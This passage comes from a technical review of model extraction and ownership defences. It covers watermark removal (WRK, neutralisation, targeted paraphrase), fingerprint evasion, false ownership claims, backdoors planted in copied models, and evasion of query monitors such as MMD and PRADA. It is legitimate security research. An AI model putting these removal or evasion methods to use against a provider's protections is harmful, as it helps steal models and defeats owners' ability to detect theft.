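The removal attack WRK cut an entangled watermark's match rate on trigger inputs from 99.9% to 8.8% while lowering the model's accuracy by only 0.5 points. Unmarked models matched on 17.5% of those inputs, so the watermark no longer provided usable evidence. These figures come from attacks on the marked target model itself, as if the thief had its weights. None of the eight older removal methods tested removed every watermark, and one that prunes neurons left the entangled watermark intact. Earlier claims that entangled watermarks resist removal therefore rested on attacks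 poorly suited to removing them.

### Text watermarks that pass into a substitute

Language models can carry a watermark in their choice of words. In a scheme called KGW, a secret function of the preceding tokens divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before each new token, and the provider makes the green tokens slightly more likely. If a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is green and a text of $T$ tokens contains $G$ green ones, the owner calculates

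$$z = \frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}.$$

If half of the vocabulary is green, about 500 of every 1,000 tokens in unmarked text should be green. Finding 560 gives a $z$ of 3.8 and a p-value of about 0.00007. A substitute trained on marked text tends to prefer the same tokens after the same words, so the owner can run the same test on the substitute's own text.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, found that whether a substitute model inherits a detectable watermark depends heavily on the window size. This is the number of tokens in the window, counting the new token and the preceding ones that determine its list of favoured tokens. With a window of 2, a million tokens of a substitute's writing gave overwhelming evidence of the KGW watermark. With a window of 4, the evidence was weak (p = 0.14). Longer windows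 have so many possible token combinations that the substitute rarely sees the same one often enough to learn the watermark's preference. SynthID-Text, a watermark that Google uses in Gemini, was already undetectable at a window of 3.

More encouragingly for owners, *TextSeal* (2026) reports that three watermarks, including SynthID with a window of 3, passed into a substitute trained on reasoning traces. The traces had first been filtered for quality, so discarding poor answers doesn't necessarily remove a watermark. The studies may differ on SynthID because of their training data or how they tested for the watermark.

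Rewriting is a more serious threat than filtering. Pan and colleagues tried it in two forms, an ordinary paraphrase of every answer and a targeted one that avoids tokens the watermark seems to favour. They also tried neutralisation, in which the thief trains on the marked answers and corrects the substitute's word choices afterwards:

$$\ell'(x) = \ell(x) - \delta' D(x),$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the substitute's score for token $x$, $D(x)$ measures how strongly the thief suspects that the watermark favours it, and $\delta'$ sets the strength of the correction.

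The thief estimates $D$ by comparing the substitute's predictions before and after training, on many passages that end in the same words. The knowledge the substitute gains in training changes its predictions differently in each passage, but the watermark shifts them the same way every time, so averaging over the passages leaves mostly the watermark. The thief doesn't need to know which watermarking scheme the provider uses.

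The table shows results for Llama-7B after training on 200,000 answers watermarked using KGW with a window of 2. MT-Bench scores written answers out of 10, and the model scored 2.64 before training.

| | p-value, 10,000 tokens | p-value, 30,000 tokens | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | $4\times10^{-28}$ | $8\times10^{-79}$ | 3.99 |
| Ordinary paraphrase | 0.002 | $1\times10^{-7}$ | 3.40 |
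| Targeted paraphrase | 0.69 | 0.74 | 2.94 |
| Neutralisation | 0.10 | 0.012 | 4.02 |

Targeted paraphrasing removed the watermark, but it also destroyed more than three-quarters of what the substitute had gained from training. Neutralisation appears to leave a weak signal, so Pan and colleagues go too far in concluding that it also removes the watermark thoroughly. After neutralisation, the watermark test's p-value falls as the text gets longer, at the rate expected from a weak signal. If the trend continues, the p-value would reach about 0.00002 at 100,000 tokens, which an owner could easily collect from a public service.

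Against this watermark, the thief had to choose between a good copy with a faint trace and a poor copy without one. But with a window of 3, neutralisation left no detectable trace in a million tokens and lowered the substitute's MT-Bench score by only about 3%.

Neutralisation also took under 4 hours to prepare on eight graphics cards, compared with 32 to 37 hours for paraphrasing, and added only about 7 milliseconds for each token the substitute generates.

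Training on several providers' answers weakens the evidence even if nobody tries to remove the watermarks. In one test, half of the answers carried KGW and half carried SynthID-Text. The p-value for KGW rose from $4\times10^{-28}$ to $6\times10^{-9}$, and for SynthID-Text from $7\times10^{-11}$ to 0.003. Both results are still evidence, and a longer text would strengthen them. Two KGW watermarks with exactly opposite lists cancelled out, but two real providers are unlikely to choose such lists. A larger number of providers is a more realistic problem. As Pan and colleagues added sources with random lists and kept the total amount of data fixed, detection grew harder while the substitute performed about as well. The companies accused in the US agencies' September advisory allegedly copied four families of models, so such mixtures may be common.

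*Asking Back* (2026) describes a watermark that doesn't depend on individual tokens. The provider uses a system prompt to give the target a recognisable habit, which a substitute picks up from the target's answers. In one case, the substitute showed the habit more reliably than the target did. A thief who notices the habit could presumably ask a paraphrasing model to remove it, much as capable models removed the unhelpful styles of anti-distillation defences.

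### Fingerprints and honest competitors

Dataset inference, the fingerprint based on distance from the decision boundary, needs no trigger inputs. The owner adds noise to each private training example in a random direction, one step at a time, until the suspect model changes its answer. The number of steps shows roughly how far the example lies from the boundary. The owner repeats this in many directions, does the same with public examples, and tests whether the private ones lie significantly farther from the boundary. Measuring 100 examples can take 30,000 queries.

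The difficulty is that an honest competitor's model may also treat the private examples as typical. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, analysed a simplified linear model trained on different data from the same distribution as the owner's. The probability of wrongly calling it stolen is

$$P = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{kD}}{2\sqrt{2m}}\right),$$

where $k$ is the number of private examples in the test, $m$ is the size of the training set, $D$ is the number of noisy features in each input, and $\Phi$ gives the area under a bell curve up to a point. With 50,000 training examples and ten noisy features, a test with ten private examples accuses the innocent model 49% of the time, almost the same as tossing a coin. A test with 10,000 examples still does so 31% of the time, and it reveals a fifth of the private data. Szyller and colleagues also proved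 that false accusations occur with more realistic models and confirmed it by experiment.

A thief can evade dataset inference with adversarial training, which teaches a model to give the same answer after small changes to the input. This changes the distances that dataset inference measures. In experiments, a thief who had stolen the training data itself avoided detection this way, but the model lost about 6 to 13 points of accuracy, a large loss for someone who wants a competitive product.

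Lukas and colleagues designed a fingerprint, called conferrable adversarial examples, to distinguish stolen copies from models that honest competitors trained independently. The owner trains copies of the target and independent models for the same task, then searches for altered images that make the target and its copies give the same wrong answer but don't make the independent models give it. This should reduce false accusations if the owner's independent models resemble the ones competitors build.

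### False claims made on purpose

An owner could also falsely accuse a competitor of theft. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an accuser who trains a model and several independent ones on similar data, then makes adversarial examples that fool all of them. The accuser registers these examples as trigger inputs, together with the models' answers to them, under a trusted timestamp before the competitor's model exists. Such examples often fool other models trained for the same task, so they will probably fool the competitor's model in the same way. Its answers would then match the registered ones, and it would look stolen.

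The false-claim attack worked on every scheme tested, including entangled watermarks, DAWN, dataset inference and conferrable examples, at the threshold Liu and colleagues consider most realistic. That threshold is the average match rate of some real copies and some independent models. For conferrable examples on CIFAR-10, the threshold was 57.5%, and an independent model with a different architecture and different training data matched 94.3%. Liu and colleagues also built a false claim against Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, which matched 68.4% of the trigger inputs. Most of the false claims still succeeded at the strictest threshold.

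The p-value gives no protection here because it depends on the assumed chance match rate. A model that was not stolen but matches 94% of the trigger inputs would match about 28 out of 30 in the earlier example, and the formula would make theft look practically certain. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports that other existing fingerprints have the same weakness and proposes a new fingerprint to resist false claims.

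A court or other third party could defend against this by training several independent models and running the accuser's trigger inputs on them. If these models also look stolen, the claim is worthless. The third party could also choose the trigger inputs itself. This doesn't work for DAWN, whose triggers come from customers' queries, or for dataset inference, where the accuser can manipulate the training data. An honest developer can also use adversarial training, which in one test reduced the match rate from 94.3% to 32.5% but lowered the developer's model accuracy by 3 points.

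Text watermarks may cause false accusations even when nobody cheats. People post text written by language models all over the web, so a developer who trains on web pages could inherit a provider's watermark without querying its model. The watermark would show where some of the training text came from, but not who collected it or whether they broke any rules.

### Newer defences

*HoneypotNet* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses the target model's answers to plant a backdoor in a copy trained on them. The backdoor is a hidden response to a secret trigger, in this case a small image patch that the thief never sees. The provider replaces only the target's last layer and trains the new one in a loop. In each round, the provider trains a stand-in for the thief's copy on the current answers, searches for a patch that makes the stand-in choose a particular class, and adjusts the layer so that its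 answers pass on this weakness while staying accurate.

Five attacks with 30,000 queries each produced copies that gave the planted answer for 52% to 93% of patched images. Copies of undefended targets gave it for at most 2%. The backdoor also transferred to copies made by Black-Box Dissector, which uses only hard labels. Those copies gave the planted answer for at least 76% of patched images.

The owner can use the patch to sabotage the copy as well as identify it. Sabotage would also hurt the thief's customers, who may not know the model is stolen. The defended target learns to respond to the patch too, so anyone who discovers the patch might be able to fool the original service.

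Wang and colleagues tried one backdoor detection method and one pruning method against HoneypotNet, and neither worked. An attack designed to defeat HoneypotNet would be a stronger test. WRK retrains a copy on strongly altered images with random labels, so it might disrupt HoneypotNet's backdoor, which relies on an adversarial patch. However, Xiao and colleagues did not include HoneypotNet among the four watermarks in their main tests of WRK.

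Neural Honeytrace needs no training. It compares the target's internal features for each query with those of secret trigger images. The more similar they are, the further it moves the answer towards a chosen class, and it sometimes replaces the label entirely. Each answer reveals little, but a copy trained on thousands of them learns the pattern. Against five adaptive attacks, its lowest success rate was 36.6% on CIFAR-10 and 25.6% on CUB-200, where the older watermarks scored 4% or less. When the thief queried with CIFAR-10's own images, the rate fell as low as 22.2%, which should still support a claim of theft.

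Part of this robustness comes from distorting the answers heavily. On CUB-200, a thief who used the answers as received got a substitute with 42.6% accuracy, compared with about 74% with the other watermarks. The distortion also made the target less accurate for customers, by more than 2 points compared with entangled watermarks or MEA-Defender. The five attacks were also general methods for cleaning up answers or working with less information. A thief who knew how Neural Honeytrace works could look for answers that lean suspiciously towards one class and discard them.

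Xiao and colleagues proposed class-feature watermarks in response to their own removal attack, WRK. The owner collects images from many unrelated classes and trains the target model to treat them all as one class. Because this method doesn't add triggers to ordinary images, there is no boundary between an ordinary image and its marked version for WRK to disturb. Extra training terms keep the watermark images close together inside the model and make their features resemble those of ordinary images, so that the watermark passes into copies. To test a suspect model, the owner checks whether it still groups the watermark images under the planted label or one other label that removal tends to produce.

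After both extraction and WRK, between 64.7% and 88.7% of the marked images did so, compared with 7% to 15% in unmarked models. The lowest figure is below the 70.15% minimum in the paper's abstract, but it is still strong evidence. The owner should name both labels before testing, since choosing the second one after seeing the answers would make chance matches more likely. WRK is a fairly easy test, because its main step targets a boundary that this watermark was designed to avoid. A harder test would be an attack that searches the copy for groups of unrelated images with the same label and retrains it to separate them.

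### Copies that stay private

An owner can run these tests only on a model that answers queries. Xiao and colleagues assume that the thief offers the copy as a competing service, and the other defences for classifiers need similar access. If the thief uses the copy privately, for example to prepare adversarial examples against the target, the owner cannot query it. Text watermarks can be checked in slightly more cases, because the owner can test text that the thief publishes, provided there is enough of it and the owner knows which model wrote it. A company could also keep the copy private and use the copy's answers to train the model it sells. The watermark would then have to survive a second round of training, on data that the company could clean first.

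## What do tests of many defences against many attacks show?

Most evidence so far comes from tests of a single defence, each with its own models, data and attacker. Two studies from 2026 compared many defences for language models under matched conditions. In March, Jiang released DistillGuard, which tests nine settings of simple defences against one simple attacker. In October, Liu and colleagues released a benchmark of six attacks and ten defences, along with two further attacks that rewrite the target model's answers before training on them.

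### Nine settings against a simple attacker

Jiang's target was Qwen3-14B with reasoning mode off, and the substitute started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The 10,000 prompts covered mathematics, programming and open-ended requests. The defences reworded every answer, replaced some answers with plausible wrong ones, removed the reasoning, or cut answers off after a set number of tokens. The table shows the substitute's scores on tests of mathematics, programming and conversation (marked out of 10). The last column shows how much each defence lowered the target's own mathematics score.

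| | Maths | Programming | Conversation | Customers' loss in maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute before training | 68.4% | 94.5% | 8.04 | – |
| No defence | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Light rewording | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | about 0 |
| Substantial rewording | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 0 |
| Complete rewording | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 8% |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 4% |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 13% |
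| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 24% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 84% |
| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 13% |
| Cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 4% |

Only one of the 27 defended scores is far below its undefended score: the mathematics score with the reasoning removed. The rest are between 93% and 103% of the undefended score. With 500 mathematics problems and 164 programming problems, chance can easily move a score by 2 points, so most of these differences mean little. The next clearest pattern is that the conversation score fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose.

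In the mathematics test, Jiang's program removed the reasoning after the target had finished writing, so the final answers should have been as accurate as before, but the target lost 84% of its score. Perhaps the program often picked out the wrong text (one of the markers it looks for is an equals sign), or the scoring program didn't recognise bare answers. Either fault could have lowered the substitute's score too, so the experiment probably exaggerates both the protection and the harm to customers. In programming, the same defence removed only the explanation around each function, which helps explain why the substitute lost nothing there.

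Jiang concludes that rewording fails because any change that preserves an answer's correctness and meaning also preserves its value for training. The experiment may favour this conclusion, because the rewording model was another copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and so produced answers in a style that the substitute already used.

### Does failure against a simple attacker settle the matter?

Jiang argues that a defence that fails against this attacker will also fail against a stronger one. This holds only if the attack works when there is no defence. Here, training on undefended answers lowered the substitute's scores in mathematics and programming and raised its conversation score by only 0.16. Jiang acknowledges that the benefit was marginal. A substitute that learns nothing from the original answers will probably learn nothing from slightly altered ones either, so substitutes trained on each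 set will get similar scores however good the defence is.

Rewording answers, shortening them or giving wrong ones did little damage to a substitute model that was already capable, but the results don't show whether these defences would stop a weaker substitute from catching up with a much stronger target.

Removing the reasoning did pass the test in mathematics, but a stronger attacker might still get around this defence. Jiang suggests that the attacker could have the substitute write its own reasoning and check it against the target's final answers. An attacker could also use a solver or test cases to discard planted wrong answers. Jiang tested neither method.

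### Six attacks under the same conditions

Liu and colleagues compared the attacks using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the target and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the starting substitute. The main budget was 1,000 queries. Four attacks drew their queries from a shared pool, 80% of which came from real conversations with chatbots and the rest from public question sets.

Accuracy is the average over six tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics. Fidelity here measures how similar the substitute's answers are to the target's on 3,000 open-ended prompts. Unrelated texts score about 0 and identical texts score 1. Repetition is the share of four-word sequences in an answer that repeat earlier ones.

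| Attack | Method | Accuracy | Fidelity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Trains on the target's answers as received | 61.1% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| SODA | Trains a SeqKD copy to prefer the target's answers to its own | 61.1% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| Model Leeching | Puts queries into templates and keeps only the extracted answer | 61.1% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| QEDKS | Expands three questions into 1,000 using templates and follow-ups | 59.1% | 0.349 | 0.119 |
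| LoRD | Compares the target's answers with the substitute's own attempts | 57.4% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| GAD | Trains the substitute against a model that tries to tell its answers from the target's | 55.8% | 0.148 | 0.563 |

LoRD and GAD, the more elaborate training methods, did worse on average than simply training on the answers. Model Leeching matched the best accuracy but had the lowest fidelity, presumably because it discards most of the target's wording. A defence that reduced fidelity would therefore do little to hinder an attacker who only wanted correct answers.

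Raising the number of queries from 100 to 10,000 hardly helped the attacks. SeqKD's accuracy went from 60.7% to 60.5%, while SODA gained 0.6 points, QEDKS lost 2.2 and Model Leeching lost 5.4. SeqKD's fidelity also fell, from 0.343 to 0.139, as its answers became much more repetitive. The results don't include the Llama substitute's accuracy before training, but since a hundred times as many answers hardly helped, it may have had little to gain from copying, as in Jiang's experiment.

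### Anti-distillation depends on the attack

For the defence tests, Liu and colleagues switched to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the target and the base version of Qwen2.5-7B as the substitute. They did not run every defence against every attack. The three anti-distillation defences faced SeqKD, QEDKS and SODA, with these effects on the copy:

| Attack | Accuracy without defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
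|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6% | −0.8 points | −1.1 points | −0.3 points |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | −3.5 points | +0.4 points | −0.8 points |
| SODA | 57.7% | +0.6 points | −0.2 points | −0.6 points |

Antidistillation sampling had the only sizeable effect. It also cut the QEDKS copy's fidelity from 0.142 to −0.074, while DOGe raised it to 0.180. Liu and colleagues attribute the differences between attacks to how each attack uses the answers. For example, SeqKD imitates the answers directly, while SODA turns them into pairs for comparison.

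Differences in how intensively the attacks trained the substitute may matter just as much. SeqKD went through its examples once, while QEDKS went through them twice with a learning rate (the size of each training step) ten times as high. Without any defence, the SeqKD copy's fidelity was −0.019 and SODA's was 0.043, so their answers were hardly closer to the target's than unrelated text, which left a defence little copying to prevent. Training the substitute equally intensively in all three attacks would show whether the difference comes from the attacks themselves.

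The choice of tests also makes it hard to compare these effects with the large ones in the original papers. In the benchmark, five of the six accuracy tests are multiple-choice, most of the queries are ordinary chat, and the target doesn't write long reasoning traces for the defences to alter. Average accuracy could stay almost the same even if a defence seriously damaged the substitute's ability to do mathematics.

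### Monitors catch generated queries but miss natural ones

Liu and colleagues tested three monitors on batches of 50 queries from SeqKD and QEDKS. They adapted the image monitors PRADA and SEAT to text. The third monitor, MMD, turns each query into a vector and checks whether the batch is distributed like past honest traffic.

| Monitor | SeqKD batches caught | QEDKS batches caught | Honest batches flagged |
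|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |

QEDKS sends a thousand related questions derived from three starting points, which form an unusual pattern. SeqKD is harder for monitors to detect because it mostly sends messages that real people wrote to chatbots. Monitors for image classifiers similarly fail against attacks that use natural photographs.

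The false-alarm rates are almost meaningless because they were measured on only four honest batches. PRADA's 25% means that it wrongly flagged one batch. A monitor that wrongly flags half of all honest batches would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the four.

MMD did much better in the paper that proposed it, *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026). With 1,500 queries in each batch, it caught every batch that came entirely from an attacker and flagged 0.3% of honest ones. Some of the attackers sent natural sentences from Wikipedia, but the honest customers sent other kinds of text, such as film reviews. When the attacker supplied only 5% of a batch, MMD caught 59% of the batches. On a smaller set of comparisons with the same 5% share, detection fell from 74% with 1,500 queries per batch to 1% with 100.

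The benchmark's 50-query batches may therefore have put MMD at a disadvantage. But a SeqKD attack with 1,000 queries would end before filling a batch of 1,500. A provider could fill batches sooner by combining traffic from many accounts, although the attacker's queries would then make up a smaller share of each batch.

MMD also needs a clean record of honest traffic. When the attacker's queries made up 5% of that record, the monitor flagged 63% of honest batches. In the same paper, PRADA's original procedure was no better than guessing on text, flagging 49% of attackers and 52% of honest users.

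### Most copies show no sign of a watermark

The benchmark tests three watermarks meant to carry over into a copied model. Antidistillation fingerprinting (ADFP) favours words that should leave a strong trace in a model trained on them. GINSEW hides a regular wave in the word probabilities. Radioactivity looks for traces of a green-list watermark like KGW. None changed the copies' accuracy by more than 0.7 points or gave usable evidence of copying.

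ADFP gave the SeqKD and SODA copies a score of zero, whether or not their training answers carried the mark. For QEDKS, its score corresponds to a p-value of about 0.88, which is no evidence. Under QEDKS, GINSEW's score was 24 times as high for the marked copy as for the unmarked one, which Liu and colleagues call its clearest separation, but both scores were below $10^{-19}$. *Protecting Language Generation Models via Invisible Watermarking* (Zhao, Wang and Li, 2023), which proposed GINSEW, used a threshold of 5 and measured scores between 11 and 23 in real copies.

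The Radioactivity test produced a false alarm for QEDKS. It gave a p-value of about $2.6\times10^{-8}$ for a copy trained on answers with no watermark, almost the same as for the marked copy, so an owner relying on it would have mistaken this result for strong evidence of a watermark.

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes a mistake that can cause such false alarms. If the test counts the same word sequence repeatedly, or counts sequences already present in a marked prompt, even a model that wasn't trained on marked text can get an average p-value below $10^{-30}$. Removing these repeats fixed the problem in the paper's tests. The benchmark's false alarm may have the same cause, but its results don't show whether it does.

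The benchmark also used settings likely to produce a weak signal. Its Radioactivity watermark uses the four preceding tokens to choose which words to favour. When Sander and colleagues used four tokens, the typical p-value was about 0.04, compared with less than $10^{-9}$ when they used two. Their main experiments also had 100,000 training examples, while the benchmark had 1,000.

The benchmark also differs in training only adapters, small sets of extra weights added to the model. In one of Sander and colleagues' comparisons, training only adapters weakened the evidence from about $10^{-32}$ to $10^{-11}$. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) also uses adapters, but sets their rank, which determines their size, to 128, compared with 16 in the benchmark. These differences make the benchmark a poor test of whether the watermarks work as designed, but they suggest that an owner may find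 no mark in a copy made with few queries and light training.

### The lineage check favours the wrong models

DuFFin is a fingerprint that checks whether a suspect model answers questions as the target does, without changing the target's answers. Liu and colleagues compared answers to 508 multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Copied from the target in this test? | Agreement with the target |
|---|---|---|
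| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | No | 54.7% |
| QEDKS copy | Yes | 46.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | No | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 27.8% |
| SODA copy | Yes | 25.4% |
| SeqKD copy | Yes | 25.2% |

Across the 12 possible pairs of a copy and a model that isn't one, the copy agreed more with the target in only two. Guessing would be right in about six. Two capable models will agree on most questions even without copying. The two models with the highest agreement also come from the same company as the target, so they are not fully independent of it. A fairer test would include more independent models of similar ability. But the SeqKD and SODA copies agreed with the target slightly less than the untouched Qwen2.5-7B did, so changing the comparison models would not make them look copied.

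### Rewriting lowers quality, but there was no mark to remove

Liu and colleagues tested two ways of rewriting marked answers before SeqKD training. One used the paraphrasing model DIPPER, and the other translated each answer into French and back. They say these tests used the Llama models. A copy trained on unmarked answers had 58.3% accuracy and a fidelity of 0.374.

| Training answers | ADFP: accuracy | ADFP: fidelity | GINSEW: accuracy | GINSEW: fidelity | Radioactivity: accuracy | Radioactivity: fidelity |
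|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked, as received | 60.3% | 0.325 | 56.3% | 0.376 | 58.1% | 0.377 |
| Paraphrased | 56.7% | 0.140 | 56.2% | 0.167 | 56.1% | 0.173 |
| Translated and back | 48.9% | 0.035 | 51.1% | 0.047 | 48.6% | 0.088 |

Translation lowered accuracy by 5 to 11 points. Paraphrasing lowered it by 0.1 to 3.6 points, which may be little more than noise. The copy trained on unmarked answers scored almost 3 points lower than the SeqKD copy in the main comparison of attacks, although the stated models, attack and budget were the same. Fidelity fell further, but partly because it is measured by comparing the substitute's answers with the target's original wording. That loss may not matter to an attacker who wants the target's abilities rather than its style.

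A watermark provides evidence only if its detector can tell copies trained on marked answers from copies trained on unmarked ones. If the p-value is 0.5 for an unmarked copy and $10^{-8}$ for a marked one, an attack that raises the marked copy's p-value to 0.5 has removed the evidence. If the detector already scores the two copies alike, a weaker score after rewriting is not evidence that the attack removed the watermark. Liu and colleagues state this rule and apply it to ADFP, which scored zero throughout, and to GINSEW, which gave the unmarked copy a higher score than the marked one.

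They judge Radioactivity less strictly, counting its results as a partial weakening of the watermark. Its p-value was 0.901 for the unmarked copy, 0.309 for the marked one, 0.528 after paraphrasing and 0.797 after translation. But an innocent model would get a p-value of 0.309 or lower in almost a third of tests, so the marked copy had no convincing signal to weaken.

The two rewriting methods are also crude. Ngo and Chattopadhyay call DIPPER a legacy attack, and in their tests it failed where a more capable language model succeeded. Rewriting would therefore probably harm a well-equipped attacker's results less than the table suggests. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* similarly reports that another simple paraphraser made altered traces even worse for training because it further damaged their structure.

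### What the two studies agree on

Both studies found that altering answers seldom has much effect on the copy. They also found that the same defence can have very different results depending on the task (in DistillGuard) or the attack (in the benchmark). A provider can't assume that a defence that works for mathematics will also protect programming, or that one that stops QEDKS will also stop SeqKD.

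The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the studies share several limits. Both used open models from 2024 and 2025 that were far less capable than today's commercial models. Jiang sent 10,000 queries and most of the benchmark's tests used 1,000, but Anthropic has accused companies of collecting millions of exchanges. In both studies, some undefended copies gained little or nothing from the target, which makes it hard to tell a failed defence from a failed attack.

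Neither study tried the attacks that did the most damage to antidistillation sampling. These include Libon and colleagues' clean-up script and repeated queries, Allouah and colleagues' reweighting, and Javaheri and colleagues' reinforcement learning. The benchmark's rewriting attacks targeted only the watermarks. Its most favourable result for anti-distillation, the 3.5 points that QEDKS lost, might therefore not hold against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

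The testers also had to build or adapt most of the defences. Jiang wrote simple versions of general ideas instead of testing published systems. Liu and colleagues chose their own settings for other researchers' defences, and GINSEW's near-zero scores suggest that it, at least, didn't work as intended. Two of Liu's group had also helped to devise MMD and one had helped to devise QEDKS, so the group was not entirely neutral. Before anyone repeats the comparison, the designers of each defence could check that it works in the shared set-up, and the testers could confirm that the undefended copy clearly outperforms the untouched substitute.
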